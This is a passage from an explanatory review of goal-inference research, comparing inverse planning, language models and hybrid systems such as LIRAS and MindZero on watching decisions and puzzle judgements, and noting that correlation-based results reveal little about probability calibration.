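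The researchers' model uses ordinary inverse planning without a language model. It infers the second player's possible goals from the steps so far and, for each goal, simulates what the player would do next. It then estimates how much those next steps would reveal about the goal, and keeps watching only if it expects that to make the whole task more efficient. The number of steps it watched in each game correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched.

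In one game, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps and the model for 3. By then, the second player had turned towards the only wizard on that side. With two more wizards, both watched for 7 steps. In another game, people stopped watching after about 4 steps and the model after 3, once it was clear that the second player was going for a treasure that didn't require the amulet the watching player needed. A model that ignored the second player's goal watched for 9 steps in a similar game.

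### Is explicit planning still necessary?

The best argument for keeping a planner is that an action can mean something different when the rules change. A planner recalculates which routes make sense under the new rules, while a language model may keep relying on familiar patterns, as o3 seems to have done with the reusable keys. Liao and colleagues' results also suggest that a language model can identify what a person believes and still fail to infer their goal without extra structure.

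However, o3 alone was about as close to people's judgements as LIRAS in four of the five gem puzzles, and developers have since released much stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash helped real people about as much as MindZero did, without any special training in inverse planning. Hybrids also have weaknesses. LIRAS needs a grid, a list of the allowed actions and clearly stated rules, whereas a person can often work out unstated rules from common sense. The planner in LIRAS will also give wrong answers if the language model writes down the wrong rules.

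LAIP, AutoToM and MindZero are stronger evidence for using explicit hypotheses and probabilities than for using explicit planning. LAIP and AutoToM use Bayes' rule, but a language model estimates how likely each action is, so neither searches for a plan. MindZero used a planner to train its grid-world model but a language model to train its household model.

Most of these studies also provide little evidence about calibration. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, and correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the probabilities. If an observer reported 0.6 whenever it should have reported 0.9, and 0.4 whenever it should have reported 0.1, its reports would still correlate perfectly with the correct probabilities. A robot that relied on this observer and waited until it was 80% sure before helping would never help.
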